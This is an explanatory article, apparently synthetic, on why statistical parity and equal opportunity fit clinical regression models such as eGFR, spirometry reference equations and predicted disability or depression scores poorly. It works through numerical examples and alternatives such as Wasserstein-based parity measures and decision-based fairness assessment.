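# Why statistical parity and equal opportunity fit clinical regression models poorly, and what can replace them

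## What does a clinical regression model predict, and what do the two fairness measures compare?

A clinical regression model uses facts about a patient to estimate a clinical quantity, such as a disability score or the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. A classifier instead sorts patients into classes such as ill and healthy. Either kind of model can make larger or more lopsided errors for some groups than for others, where a group is a set of patients who share a protected attribute such as sex, race, age band or native language. Researchers look for these differences with fairness measures, which are formulas that compare a model's output between groups. Two of the best known, statistical parity and equal opportunity, come from work on yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Both compare how often the members of each group get a yes.

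### Four quantities that models predict

About a third of patients who have surgery for degenerative conditions of the lower back report no substantial improvement a year later. Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, built models that predict before surgery how disabled a patient will be twelve months afterward. Disability is measured by the Oswestry Disability Index, a ten-item questionnaire about topics such as pain, walking and sleep, scored from 0 (no disability) to 100. The models use 22 facts about each patient, and the data came from the Norwegian spine surgery registry, with 18,377 operations for a herniated disc and 24,540 for a narrowed spinal canal. The best models' predictions were off by 11 to 12 points on average.

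Most earlier models for spine surgery were classifiers that predicted success or failure. Joakimsen and colleagues object that a classifier depends on a hard cut-off and doesn't show where between success and failure a patient will land, and that two patients may feel very differently about the same improvement. They intend the predicted score for the consultation in which a surgeon and a patient decide whether to operate, and both can read it directly.

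Kidney function is a more familiar case, though few people would think to call it a prediction. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter per minute. To measure it directly, a clinic gives the patient a marker substance and follows how fast it clears, which is slow and expensive. Laboratories therefore estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* sets out the CKD-EPI equation of 2021, which the US National Kidney Foundation recommends:

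eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.1 has an estimated GFR of 58 millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface, and a man of the same age with the same creatinine has one of 77. The equation is a regression model. According to *Estimating Renal Function Following Lung Transplantation*, the developers of the CKD-EPI creatinine equations pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, compared the estimates with measured GFR, and used linear regression to find the contributions of creatinine, sex, age and race. The 2021 version leaves out race.

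Under the *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) from KDIGO, an international kidney-guideline body, laboratories flag any adult eGFR below 60 as low. Of the two 60-year-olds, only the woman gets a flag. Doctors also use the number itself to stage the disease and set drug doses. They follow it over time because a diagnosis of chronic disease requires evidence going back at least three months. In people who already have the disease, a change of more than 20% between consecutive tests exceeds ordinary variability and calls for investigation.

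Bone age is an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is. Doctors read it from a hand X-ray when they assess short stature, early or late puberty and hormonal disorders, or plan surgery. In *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models*, Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues (2026) ran three models on normal hand X-rays from 7,189 children. Each model estimates bone age in months. On a separate test set with expert labels, the models' average errors ranged from 4.6 to 6.2 months. Clinicians compare the estimate with the child's actual age, and a gap in either direction can matter.

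Predicting a depression score is closer to classification. The PHQ-8 questionnaire has eight items, each scored from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 to 24. A total of 10 or more counts as depressed. *U-Fair* (2025), a paper on automated depression detection, describes earlier models that predict the total and then apply the cut-off, and others that have separate outputs for the total and the class.

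### Quantities and the probabilities of events

Most of the literature on fairness in clinical prediction concerns another kind of number, the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop one. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) includes this probability in its definition of a clinical prediction model. Its examples of models with a real effect on practice are QRISK3, for cardiovascular disease, and FRAX, for fractures. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, also concentrates on yes-or-no outcomes and covers continuous ones only in a supplement.

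Kidney medicine uses both kinds of number, sometimes for the same patient. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys work now. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) predict whether a high-risk patient will reach end-stage kidney disease within a year. The American Pharmacists Association's *Experts update CKD guidelines* reports that the 2024 guideline moves doctors away from using eGFR thresholds alone and towards risk calculators such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation.

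The two kinds of model differ in how their predictions can be checked. If an event model gives a patient a 30% chance of kidney failure within the year, the kidneys will either fail or not, and neither outcome makes the prediction right or wrong for that patient. It can only be checked over many patients. A regression model's estimate can be checked for a single patient. If a patient's eGFR is 58 and a direct measurement gives 70, the estimate was 12 too low, so the error has both a size and a direction. However, only event models have a group of people to whom the event happened, which a fairness measure can single out.

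A model called a "regression" may predict either a probability or a continuous outcome. Nakamoto and colleagues use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event. For continuous outcomes, which they treat in an appendix, they change both the model and the fairness measure, and compare the groups' average errors.

Researchers can also turn a quantity into an event by splitting it at a threshold. Joakimsen and colleagues predict pain after surgery as a number from 0 to 10. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* split pain scores into low (4 or less) and high before training its models, so it could apply both statistical parity and equal opportunity.

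### Where the two measures come from

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires a decision to be independent of group membership. A bank satisfies it by approving the same share of loan applicants in every group. The measure was already widely used when *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity as a replacement. The paper's examples were loans, college places and promotions, and its case study used American credit scores.

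"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" makes two objections to statistical parity, both of which go back to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a bank can satisfy statistical parity by lending to creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another, as long as the percentages match. Second, where groups repay at different rates, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment. Equal opportunity applies only to people who would repay, and requires that the same share of them get a loan in every group. Equalised odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, also requires this for people who would default.

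Medicine borrowed these measures from other fields. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in the clinical prediction literature, but researchers had explicitly defined only 19 of them for health care. Many were tested on credit scoring or predictions of reoffending. None of the seven metrics in the same category as statistical parity originated in health care.

Equal opportunity has been better received than statistical parity. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes equal opportunity and equalised odds as the usual ways to put fairness into practice in clinical prediction. Gao and colleagues report that health researchers seldom use statistical parity because many diseases really are more common in some groups. Multiple sclerosis, for example, affects more women than men. Nakamoto and colleagues chose equal opportunity for their kidney failure model because, they argue,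 it suits cases where a diagnosis does much more good than harm, so that a missed case is far worse than a false alarm. Whether this condition holds needs to be checked for each application.

### Both measures worked out once

The worked examples from here on use two invented groups of patients, A and B, and an invented severity score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a patient is more ill. Real clinical scales make awkward examples because a high value means different things on different scales. A high disability score is bad, a high eGFR is mostly good, and a bone age can be worrying whether it is above or below the child's actual age.

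Suppose a clinic counts everyone with a true severity score of 50 or more as ill, and flags for treatment everyone whose predicted score is 50 or more. With 100 patients in each group, the results might be these:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 32 | 14 |
| Ill, not flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Not ill, flagged | 6 | 8 |
| Not ill, not flagged | 54 | 72 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 |

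Write Ŷ = 1 for a patient whom the model flags and Y = 1 for a patient who is truly ill. The statistical parity difference compares the shares of all patients who get a flag:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group B) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = 22/100 − 38/100 = −0.16

The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison among the truly ill only. It is a difference in true positive rates, which doctors call sensitivity:

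P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = 14/20 − 32/40 = −0.10

Zero means parity in both cases. The sign depends on convention. Nakamoto and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive value means the group does worse than the reference group. Some researchers instead report a ratio, for which parity is 1. *Preparing for the bedside*, on a model of postpartum depression risk, reports statistical parity as both a difference and a ratio. The ratio here is 22/38, or 0.58, well below the 0.8 minimum under the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

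A perfect model would flag exactly the patients who are ill, 40 in group A and 20 in group B. The equal opportunity difference would fall to zero, but the statistical parity difference would widen from −0.16 to −0.20 because group B has fewer ill people to flag.

If we instead keep the imperfect model and flag another 16 healthy patients in group B, both groups have 38 flags and the statistical parity difference improves to zero. The equal opportunity difference stays at −0.10 because no ill patient's result has changed. Neither measure reflects that these 16 people face treatment they do not need.

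### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Gao and colleagues group fairness measures, including statistical parity and equal opportunity, under three general criteria. Independence holds when predictions have the same distribution in every group. Separation holds when, among people with the same true value, predictions have the same distribution in every group. Sufficiency holds when, among people who receive the same prediction, true values have the same distribution in every group.

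Statistical parity is independence applied to a yes-or-no decision. Equal opportunity is the half of separation that concerns the positive class. The other half happens to hold in the table, because the model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups (6 of 60 and 8 of 80). Sufficiency fails because flags are correct for 84% of flagged patients in group A and 64% in group B. When a condition is more common in one group, no two of the three criteria can both hold, except in special cases such as a perfect predictor, so choosing a measure also means deciding which inequalities to accept.

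Statistical parity and equalised odds do not require two classes. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) define statistical parity for real-valued predictions. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds for outcomes of any type, but define equal opportunity only for a binary predictor and a binary outcome.

### The assumptions behind both measures

The formulas fit loan applications well because they assume that an applicant either repays or defaults, wants the loan, and gets it if the score is high enough.

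A regression model's predictions have no classes to count until someone chooses a cutoff. A predicted disability score of 34, for example, could fall into different classes depending on the cutoff. When Joakimsen and colleagues tested their models as classifiers, they counted surgery as a success if the score fell by at least 22 points after a disc operation, but by at least 14 after an operation for a narrowed canal. An 18-point improvement therefore counted as a success only after the narrowed-canal operation.

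The measures also treat one of the two answers as the better one to receive, which Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) repeat an earlier criticism that the standard measures assume a positive decision is worth the same to everyone who gets it. That assumption is questionable even for loans, and a high severity score is not obviously a benefit to anyone.

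Finally, using either measure assumes that the decision follows directly from the prediction, as it does when a bank approves every applicant above a cut-off. Clinical decisions seldom do. KDIGO asks doctors who find a low eGFR to repeat the test before they diagnose chronic kidney disease, and to measure a second blood marker, cystatin C, if they doubt the estimate and the test is available. Two groups with equal shares of low eGFR results can therefore end up with unequal shares of diagnoses if one group gets follow-up tests less often. Similarly, the predicted disability score is discussed with the patient, who may still choose the operation despite a poor forecast.

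## Which prediction is favourable to a patient?

Statistical parity and equal opportunity both require someone to name a favourable outcome. In lending, the bank and its applicants agree that a loan is better than a refusal. Patients and doctors have no such agreement about a predicted disability score or lung test result. These values describe a patient and are not benefits that anyone hands out. Whether a higher value helps the patient depends on how people use it, and they may use it in several ways at once. If they do, the predictions alone cannot show which group fared worse.

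### What the favourable label decides

Fairness software needs a definition of the favourable outcome. AIF360, an open-source toolkit, sets the favourable label to 1 unless the user changes it. IBM's *Fairness evaluations*, the manual for a monitoring product, requires users to specify favourable and unfavourable outcomes. AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Bias Drift* describes a setting for the label values or threshold that define the positive outcome.

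A user who marks the wrong label as favourable still gets a result. The R edition of the first toolkit, AIF360 (2020), includes a test on 32,541 people whose income label is either 0 or 1, with 0 set as favourable. Label 0 applies to 69% of the group marked as privileged and 89% of the other group. The statistical parity difference is therefore +0.196 and the ratio is 1.28, which passes the 80% rule and makes the unprivileged group seem to be ahead. If 1 is the favourable label, the same counts give a difference of −0.196 and a ratio of 0.36, far below the 80% threshold.

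The invented clinic flags patients with a predicted severity score of 50 or more. A further problem is that a flag is favourable if it brings a treatment that patients want, but unfavourable if it makes them lose their driving licence.

| Group B compared with group A | Flag is favourable | No flag is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 22/100 − 38/100 = −0.16 | 78/100 − 62/100 = +0.16 |
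| Statistical parity ratio | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 14/20 − 32/40 = −0.10 | 72/80 − 54/60 = 0 |

Swapping which prediction counts as favourable reverses the sign of the statistical parity difference. A model with a difference of zero passes either way, so the choice only affects which group appears disadvantaged. For equal opportunity, the choice also determines whether we compare ill patients, who should be flagged, or healthy patients, who should not. Comparing healthy patients reveals no problem with this model, even though the model misses 30% of ill patients in group B and 20% in group A.

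A continuous prediction has no labels from which to choose a favourable one. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Fairlearn toolkit, defines statistical parity for regression as independence between predictions and group, without naming a favourable value. However, the toolkit's function for computing the difference between groups works only for classification. Anyone using this definition still has to explain why equal distributions of predictions would be good for patients. The usual reason is that each group should get its share of a benefit, which applies only if the predictions lead to one.

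### Why a clinical value is not a benefit in itself

An applicant benefits when a bank approves her application, but a patient does not benefit from a mistakenly high eGFR. If a laboratory reports an eGFR of 77 for a woman whose kidneys filter at 58, she may receive a drug dose that her kidneys cannot clear.

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) explain the difference by asking whose interests conflict. They call a prediction "polar" if one end of the scale always leads to a decision the person wants or wants to avoid. A credit score is polar because every applicant wants a high one, whether or not it is accurate, while the lender wants an accurate one. When a doctor and a patient are weighing a treatment, both want an accurate prediction, and neither gains from a falsely favourable one. They call such predictions non-polar and argue that fairness concerns don't apply to them.

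They acknowledge that a non-polar model trained on poor data can still lead to worse decisions for one group, but they call this algorithmic bias rather than unfairness. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* begins with the ordinary sense of fairness, which concerns what people are due, but for clinical models it takes fairness to mean similar performance for different types of patients. The disagreement is largely about vocabulary, since both papers advocate models that are accurate in every group.

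Medicine also has polar predictions. Patients want to rank high when a hospital rations organs or intensive care beds, and they want to rank low when a prediction could lead to involuntary commitment or quarantine. Paulus and Kent sort predictions by the decision they support. This works well when each prediction supports one decision, but many clinical predictions support several.

### Lung function: one measurement with several uses

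In a spirometry test, a patient blows into a device that records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (FVC). Doctors compare these volumes with what a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height:

percent of predicted = measured volume / predicted healthy volume × 100

The reference equation is a regression model. Because its prediction is the denominator, a higher prediction makes the same breath look worse.

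Suppose a veteran with a lung complaint from his service wants to become a firefighter, and his FEV1 is 2.7 litres. If the equation predicts 3.6 litres for a healthy man like him, he is at 75% of predicted. If it predicts 4.0 litres, he is at 67.5%. A US standard for fire departments can disqualify an applicant whose value is below 70%. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation at a 10% disability rating for an FEV1 of 71 to 80% of predicted, and at 30% for 56 to 70%. If his other readings raise no concern, he gets the job and a small payment under the lower prediction, but under the higher one he gets a larger payment and may lose the job.

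*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which draws on cases from the veterans' health system, notes that the test is also used to plan bone marrow transplants, choose the type and dose of chemotherapy, and set insurance premiums.

The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations included race and predicted lower healthy lung volumes for Black and Asian people than for White people. Its 2022 equations leave race out. This raised the predicted volume for Black patients, so the same breath is now a lower percentage of the predicted volume. For White patients, the predicted volume mostly fell, so the percentage rose.

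*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied both sets to the same Black and White patients. With the new equations, more than 10% of the Black patients were newly found to have restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air, and the number with restriction rose by nearly 40%. More than 20% of the Black patients had their impairment rated as more severe. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found the same pattern at a safety-net hospital, where normal results became less common among Black patients and more common among White and Hispanic patients. The size of the shift depends on which equations a laboratory used before.

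Projections from a national health survey to the whole US population put numbers on each use:

| Result of the test | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment without obstructed airflow | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Disqualification from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
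| Moderate or severe impairment rating for work | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

Obstructed airflow is an exception to the pattern because doctors diagnose it from the ratio of the two volumes. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports a projection that 2.6 million people would be newly identified, most of them Black, Hispanic or White, and 565,000 would no longer be identified, mostly Asian people and people outside the standard categories.

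These are projections, and some overstate the practical effect. The firefighting figures cover adults who work with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the VA has questioned the estimates. *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now*, a letter from VA clinicians, reports that six of eight facilities in one regional network had already switched to race-neutral norms.

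The choice of equation also affects access to scarce or risky treatment. On the US lung transplant waiting list of 2020, the new race-neutral equations would have moved Asian and Black candidates forward by 21 places on average, and Hispanic and White candidates back by 4. (The allocation scores in use since a 2021 update do not use spirometry.) For lung cancer surgery, by contrast, low lung function counts against the patient. In one study, US surgeons judged the same hypothetical case with different lung function results. Of those who saw the result adjusted for a Black patient, 79% recommended removing a lobe of the lung, compared with 53% of those who saw the race-neutral result.

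The same change of equation therefore makes Black patients more likely to receive compensation and less likely to get the job or the operation. The operation is not clearly a benefit either, since it can cure the cancer but is riskier for someone with weak lungs. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* objects to the old equations because they hid impairments in Black patients, which treats a finding of impairment as the favourable result. A fire service applicant would prefer a finding of no impairment. If a fairness tool requires a single favourable label, no choice is right for all of these uses.

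Accuracy doesn't settle which equations to prefer either, because the two sets predict breathing symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. At the usual cut-off for an abnormal result, the new equations identify more true cases among Black people but also produce more false positives. It is not known how many of the new findings are real disease.

### Brain models with no favourable outcome

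Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, faced the same difficulty with reference models for brain scans. These models predict how thick the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, should be in each of 148 regions. They work like a growth chart, and express a person's distance from the norm as a deviation score:

Z = (measured thickness − predicted thickness) / √(noise variance + model uncertainty)

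Researchers often read a score far from zero as a sign of illness. Rutherford and colleagues started from statistical parity, but observed that with their models "there is no decision or positive outcome". They therefore redefined parity as equal model performance in all groups. This requirement differs from statistical parity because it depends on how predictions compare with measurements, not on the predictions alone.

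They tested three models. The first was a publicly available model that used age, sex and scanning site. It had been trained on about 58,000 people whose race was not recorded. They trained the other two themselves, one with race as an input and one without. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, whose participants were mostly in their twenties and thirties, and the UK Biobank, where the average age was over 60.

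For White participants, the average deviation was close to zero in every model. The public model overestimated cortical thickness in Asian and Black participants across most of the brain, so their cortex looked too thin, which a doctor could mistake for disease. In the Human Connectome data, deviation scores differed significantly between Black and White participants in 55% of regions with the public model, 51% with the new model that left race out, and 5% with the new model that included it. In the UK Biobank, the figures were 45%, 37% and 7%.

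If performance means the raw error, before it is divided by uncertainty, including race seems to make performance less equal instead of much more equal. In the Human Connectome data, raw errors differed between Black and White participants in 56% of regions with the public model, 28% with the model that excluded race and 54% with the model that included it. Rutherford and colleagues also report higher errors in White participants in almost every model. They define error as measured minus predicted thickness, so a higher value does not necessarily mean a worse fit. We would expect higher values in White participants if the models overestimate thickness in the other groups.

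They also trained a classifier to identify race from the deviation scores. In the Human Connectome data, its average accuracy was 0.86 on scores from the public model and still 0.85 on scores from the model that included race. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The experiment is a weak test of whether including race can work. To keep enough Asian and Black participants for testing, Rutherford and colleagues put very few in the training data, where they made up 7% of 710 people in one dataset and 0.4% of 29,553 in the other. They mainly recommend collecting more representative scans.

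### Scoring the decision instead of the prediction

A defender of statistical parity and equal opportunity can reply that predictions matter because they lead to decisions, and a decision can be favourable even if the predicted number is not. On this view, a hospital should compare groups by who gets the transplant or the operation rather than by predicted lung volume.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, tried a version of this on UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the probability of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. It recommends a catheter to obtain urine if the probability is 2% or more. A second model then adds the urine results and recommends antibiotics if the probability is 5% or more. The original version of UTICalc used race, which a later version replaced with the child's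 history of infections and the duration of the fever.

The calculator did significantly better on equal opportunity without race as an input. Anderson and colleagues then built a decision tree covering the catheter, the antibiotics and what could follow, assigned each final outcome a value based on its cost in dollars, and compared the average expected value for Black children with that for other children. The gap went from −0.0151 to −0.0068, a change they report as not significant (p = 0.44). They conclude that making a model's predictions fairer does not necessarily make its results for patients fairer.

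That conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The gap more than halved, and the reported change of 0.0083 has a standard deviation of 0.0027, which is hard to reconcile with such a high p-value. The values also measure what an insurer or patient might pay, which is a poor measure of a child's discomfort or health. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such values are hard to estimate and that people may disagree about them.

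After the change, 27 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among other children, 8 gained a recommendation and 35 lost one. A catheter is good for a child whose infection would otherwise go untreated, but for a child without an infection it is an unpleasant procedure with no benefit. Counting catheters as favourable would be as arbitrary as counting high lung volumes as favourable, so the comparison needs a weight for the harm of each kind of mistake.

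Judging a model's fairness by the decisions it leads to works best when everyone affected wants the same decision and a fixed rule turns the prediction into that decision. The 2020 transplant list nearly met these conditions, because every candidate wanted a higher place and a formula set the order. Veterans' compensation also meets them if the payments are assessed separately from the firefighting jobs. Each result applies to only one use of the model, so a hospital that adds a new use needs a new assessment. When the rule is a cut-off, comparing decisions also ignores how far each prediction is from it.

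The reply is least useful when no rule connects the prediction to the decision, as with the predicted disability score before back surgery. The hospital can count how many patients in each group have surgery, but a difference could come from patients' wishes or surgeons' habits as easily as from the model.

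## What does statistical parity demand of a continuous prediction?

For a yes-or-no decision, statistical parity compares one number per group, the share that gets a yes. For a continuous prediction, Agarwal and colleagues require the groups' shares to match at every value the model can predict:

P(prediction ≥ z | group A) = P(prediction ≥ z | group B) for every value z

On the severity scale, the two groups must have equal shares of patients with predictions of 20 or more, of 50 or more, and so on for every value. Any cut-off that a clinic later applies to the predictions will then satisfy statistical parity. But Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that parity at one cut-off does not guarantee parity at another.

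The definition does not include patients' true values, so even a perfect predictor can fail parity. Suppose that true severity follows a bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 50 in group A and 40 in group B, and a standard deviation of 15 in each. A perfect predictor gives every patient the true score, so it puts 50% of group A and 25% of group B at 50 or more, and 63% of group A and 37% of group B at 45 or more. It fails parity at every threshold.

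Pfohl, Duan and colleagues raise this objection, familiar from lending, against using parity for clinical risk models in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019). They assume that patients are harmed both when a model underestimates their risk, because disease goes untreated, and when it overestimates it, because treatment has costs and side effects.

### Measuring the distance from parity

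Exact parity rarely occurs in real data, so researchers measure how far apart the groups' predictions are. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems*, list seven approaches. Some, such as correlation, suit a continuous protected attribute like age. In their own experiments, they compare two groups using the simplest measure, the difference between the groups' average predictions. In the example, this difference is 10 points.

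The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the groups' shares at any threshold. Here that gap is at 45, where the shares are 63% and 37%, so the distance is 0.26. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) defines parity as a distance of zero.

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which predictions would have to move for the two distributions to match. If the groups are the same size, we can sort each from lowest to highest prediction, pair the patients who have the same rank, and average the differences within pairs. In the example, every pair differs by 10 points. Jiang and colleagues prove that, on a scale from 0 to 1, this distance equals the gap in shares averaged over all thresholds. Dividing the 10 points by the length of the severity scale gives an average gap of 0.10.

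The three measures can disagree sharply:

| Predictions in group A | Predictions in group B | Difference in means | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 50, standard deviation 15 | Average 40, standard deviation 15 | 10 | 0.26 | 10 |
| Average 45, standard deviation 15 | Average 45, standard deviation 5 | 0 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Average 50, standard deviation 1 | Average 48, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 0.68 | 2 |

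A model could produce the middle row if it has little useful information about group B and predicts close to the average for everyone in it. The difference in means is zero, but about 5% of group A and almost nobody in group B have a prediction of 70 or more. Parity in the mean does not constrain any other feature of the distribution, as *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) acknowledges.

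In the bottom row, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is by far the largest of the three, although the groups differ by only 2 points on a 100-point scale. It depends on how many patients fall on each side of a threshold and ignores how far they are from it.

The Wasserstein distance avoids both problems, but it depends on the scale. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, 2023) warn that an organisation could hide a gap by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are alike and shrinking the parts where they differ, without changing the ranking of patients. They propose a version that weights each threshold by how many people score near it, so that only ranks matter. The drawback for clinicians is that a gap in ranks means less to a surgeon than a gap of 10 points on a disability questionnaire.

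Neither the Wasserstein nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance shows which group has the higher predictions, and this can depend on the threshold. In the middle row, group A has the larger share of patients with predictions above 60 (16% against 0.1%) but the smaller share with predictions above 30 (84% against 99.9%). Becker and colleagues handle this by splitting the total into two parts, one favouring each group.

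Like the definition, none of the three measures uses the true values. A model that predicts 45 for every patient in the example gets a perfect score of zero on each, even though its root-mean-square error is 16 points.

### The least costly repair

There are better ways to reach parity than predicting 45 for everyone. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out which predictions satisfy parity with the smallest average squared error. For two groups, their formula is:

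new prediction = p_A × (prediction at the patient's rank in group A) + p_B × (prediction at the same rank in group B)

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all patients. The resulting distribution is called the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of weighted average of the two original distributions.

A patient in group A has a true score of 65, higher than 84% of that group. The patient at the same rank in group B has a true score of 55. If the groups are equal in size, both patients get a new prediction of 60. At every rank, predictions move down by 5 points in group A and up by 5 in group B, so both groups now average 45.

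The average squared error rises from 0 to 25, which is the lowest value that parity allows in this example. (Lowering group A by 10 points and leaving group B alone would give 50.) If the clinic treats patients at 50 or more, the effects per 1,000 patients in each group are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True severity of 50 or more | 500 | 252 |
| New prediction of 50 or more | 369 | 369 |
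| Ill patients missed | 131 | 0 |
| Patients flagged unnecessarily | 0 | 117 |

The repair makes predictions too low for the sicker group. It also produces larger errors for the smaller group. If group A made up only 20% of patients, its predictions would fall by 8 points and group B's would rise by 2.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate their result with salaries, where it makes more sense. The model predicts a candidate's market salary, which may reflect discrimination. Two candidates who rank equally within their groups then arguably deserve the same pay, even if the market pays one less. But a patient with a true severity of 65 is more ill than one with a true severity of 55, whatever their ranks within their groups.

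Requiring parity over the whole scale reduces accuracy, so some recent work relaxes the requirement. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only in the tails of the distribution. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require it only at chosen thresholds or quantiles. They point out that lending audits usually look at approval rates at the cut-offs in use, and that pay-transparency rules focus on medians and quartiles.

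Their approach has a drawback for medicine, because the errors it leaves are around the threshold, where they change a patient's treatment. Suppose we require parity only at 50 in the example, with 37.6% of each group predicted at or above it, the average of the two true shares. The solution with the smallest average squared error leaves most predictions correct. It moves group A's patients with true scores between 50 and about 55 to just below 50, and raises group B's patients between about 45 and 50 to exactly 50. The average squared error falls from 25 to about 1, but the model still misses 124 ill patients per 1,000 in group A and flags 124 per 1,000 unnecessarily in group B.

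In the worked example, the full repair shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount. Algorithms that enforce parity during training can shift predictions within a group by different amounts. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, compared 1,000 predictions from an ordinary model with those from a model trained for parity. In a test on violent crime rates in American communities, scaled from 0 to 1, predictions fell by 0.06 on average, but one community's fell by 0.72 and another's rose by 0.13. Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, think customers would not accept such jumps. In a clinic, a jump that large could change a patient's predicted condition from severe to mild when the patient's actual condition had not changed.

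### Equalising women's and men's depression scores

Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2024), in *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions*, imposed statistical parity on predictions of the PHQ-8 depression score, to give women and men the same distribution of predictions. They predicted the score from 17 features of each person's speech, using data on 107 people from a collection of clinical interviews. Without the constraint, the predictions for women and men had widely different distributions, and so did the actual scores.

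Chakraborty and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each sex and gave every member of one sex a weight, chosen so that the weighted distribution of that sex's predictions comes close to the distribution of the other sex's predictions. They tested a two-step version, which fits the regressions before choosing the weights, and an "in-model" version, which does both at once.

| | Reported Wasserstein distance between women and men |
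|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 19.32 |
| Two-step version | 2.24 |
| In-model version | 0.79 |

A distance of 19 points would cover most of the PHQ-8's 24-point scale, so the figures are probably squared distances. They would then correspond to gaps of about 4.4, 1.5 and 0.9 points.

Either way the gap shrank a lot, but it is less clear what changed for the people in the study. The two-step version leaves everyone's fitted score unchanged and matches the distributions by giving some people more weight than others. The method has a setting that discourages very uneven weights, but Chakraborty and colleagues turned it off for these results. They don't report how far the equalised predictions are from people's actual PHQ-8 totals. Fitting 17 features separately for each sex also leaves only about three people per coefficient, so the predictions may not be accurate for new patients.

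Chakraborty and colleagues are concerned with automated diagnoses that feed into employment decisions. An applicant presumably wants a low depression score, so higher predictions would put a group at a disadvantage, which is an argument for parity. But the same score might also decide who is offered treatment. If one sex in the sample really was more depressed, equal distributions of predicted scores would hide some of that depression from the people offering treatment.

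### Equal disease rates as an assumption

Other medical researchers are more careful about when they expect parity. In *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025) developed a model to select smokers for lung cancer screening. They adjusted their training data using the statistical parity difference between Black and White smokers, but explicitly assumed that the two groups develop lung cancer at similar rates.

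They also tested the assumption. In their training data, 4.44% of Black and 4.10% of White smokers developed lung cancer, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). This only weakly supports equal rates, because just 5.7% of the 33,403 participants were Black. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 0.6 percentage points lower among Black smokers to 1.3 points higher, so the true rate among Black smokers could be almost a third higher than among White smokers.

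The assumption is stricter for a clinical regression model. The groups only need the same disease rate when the outcome is yes-or-no, but they need the same average, spread and proportion of very ill patients when it is a severity score.

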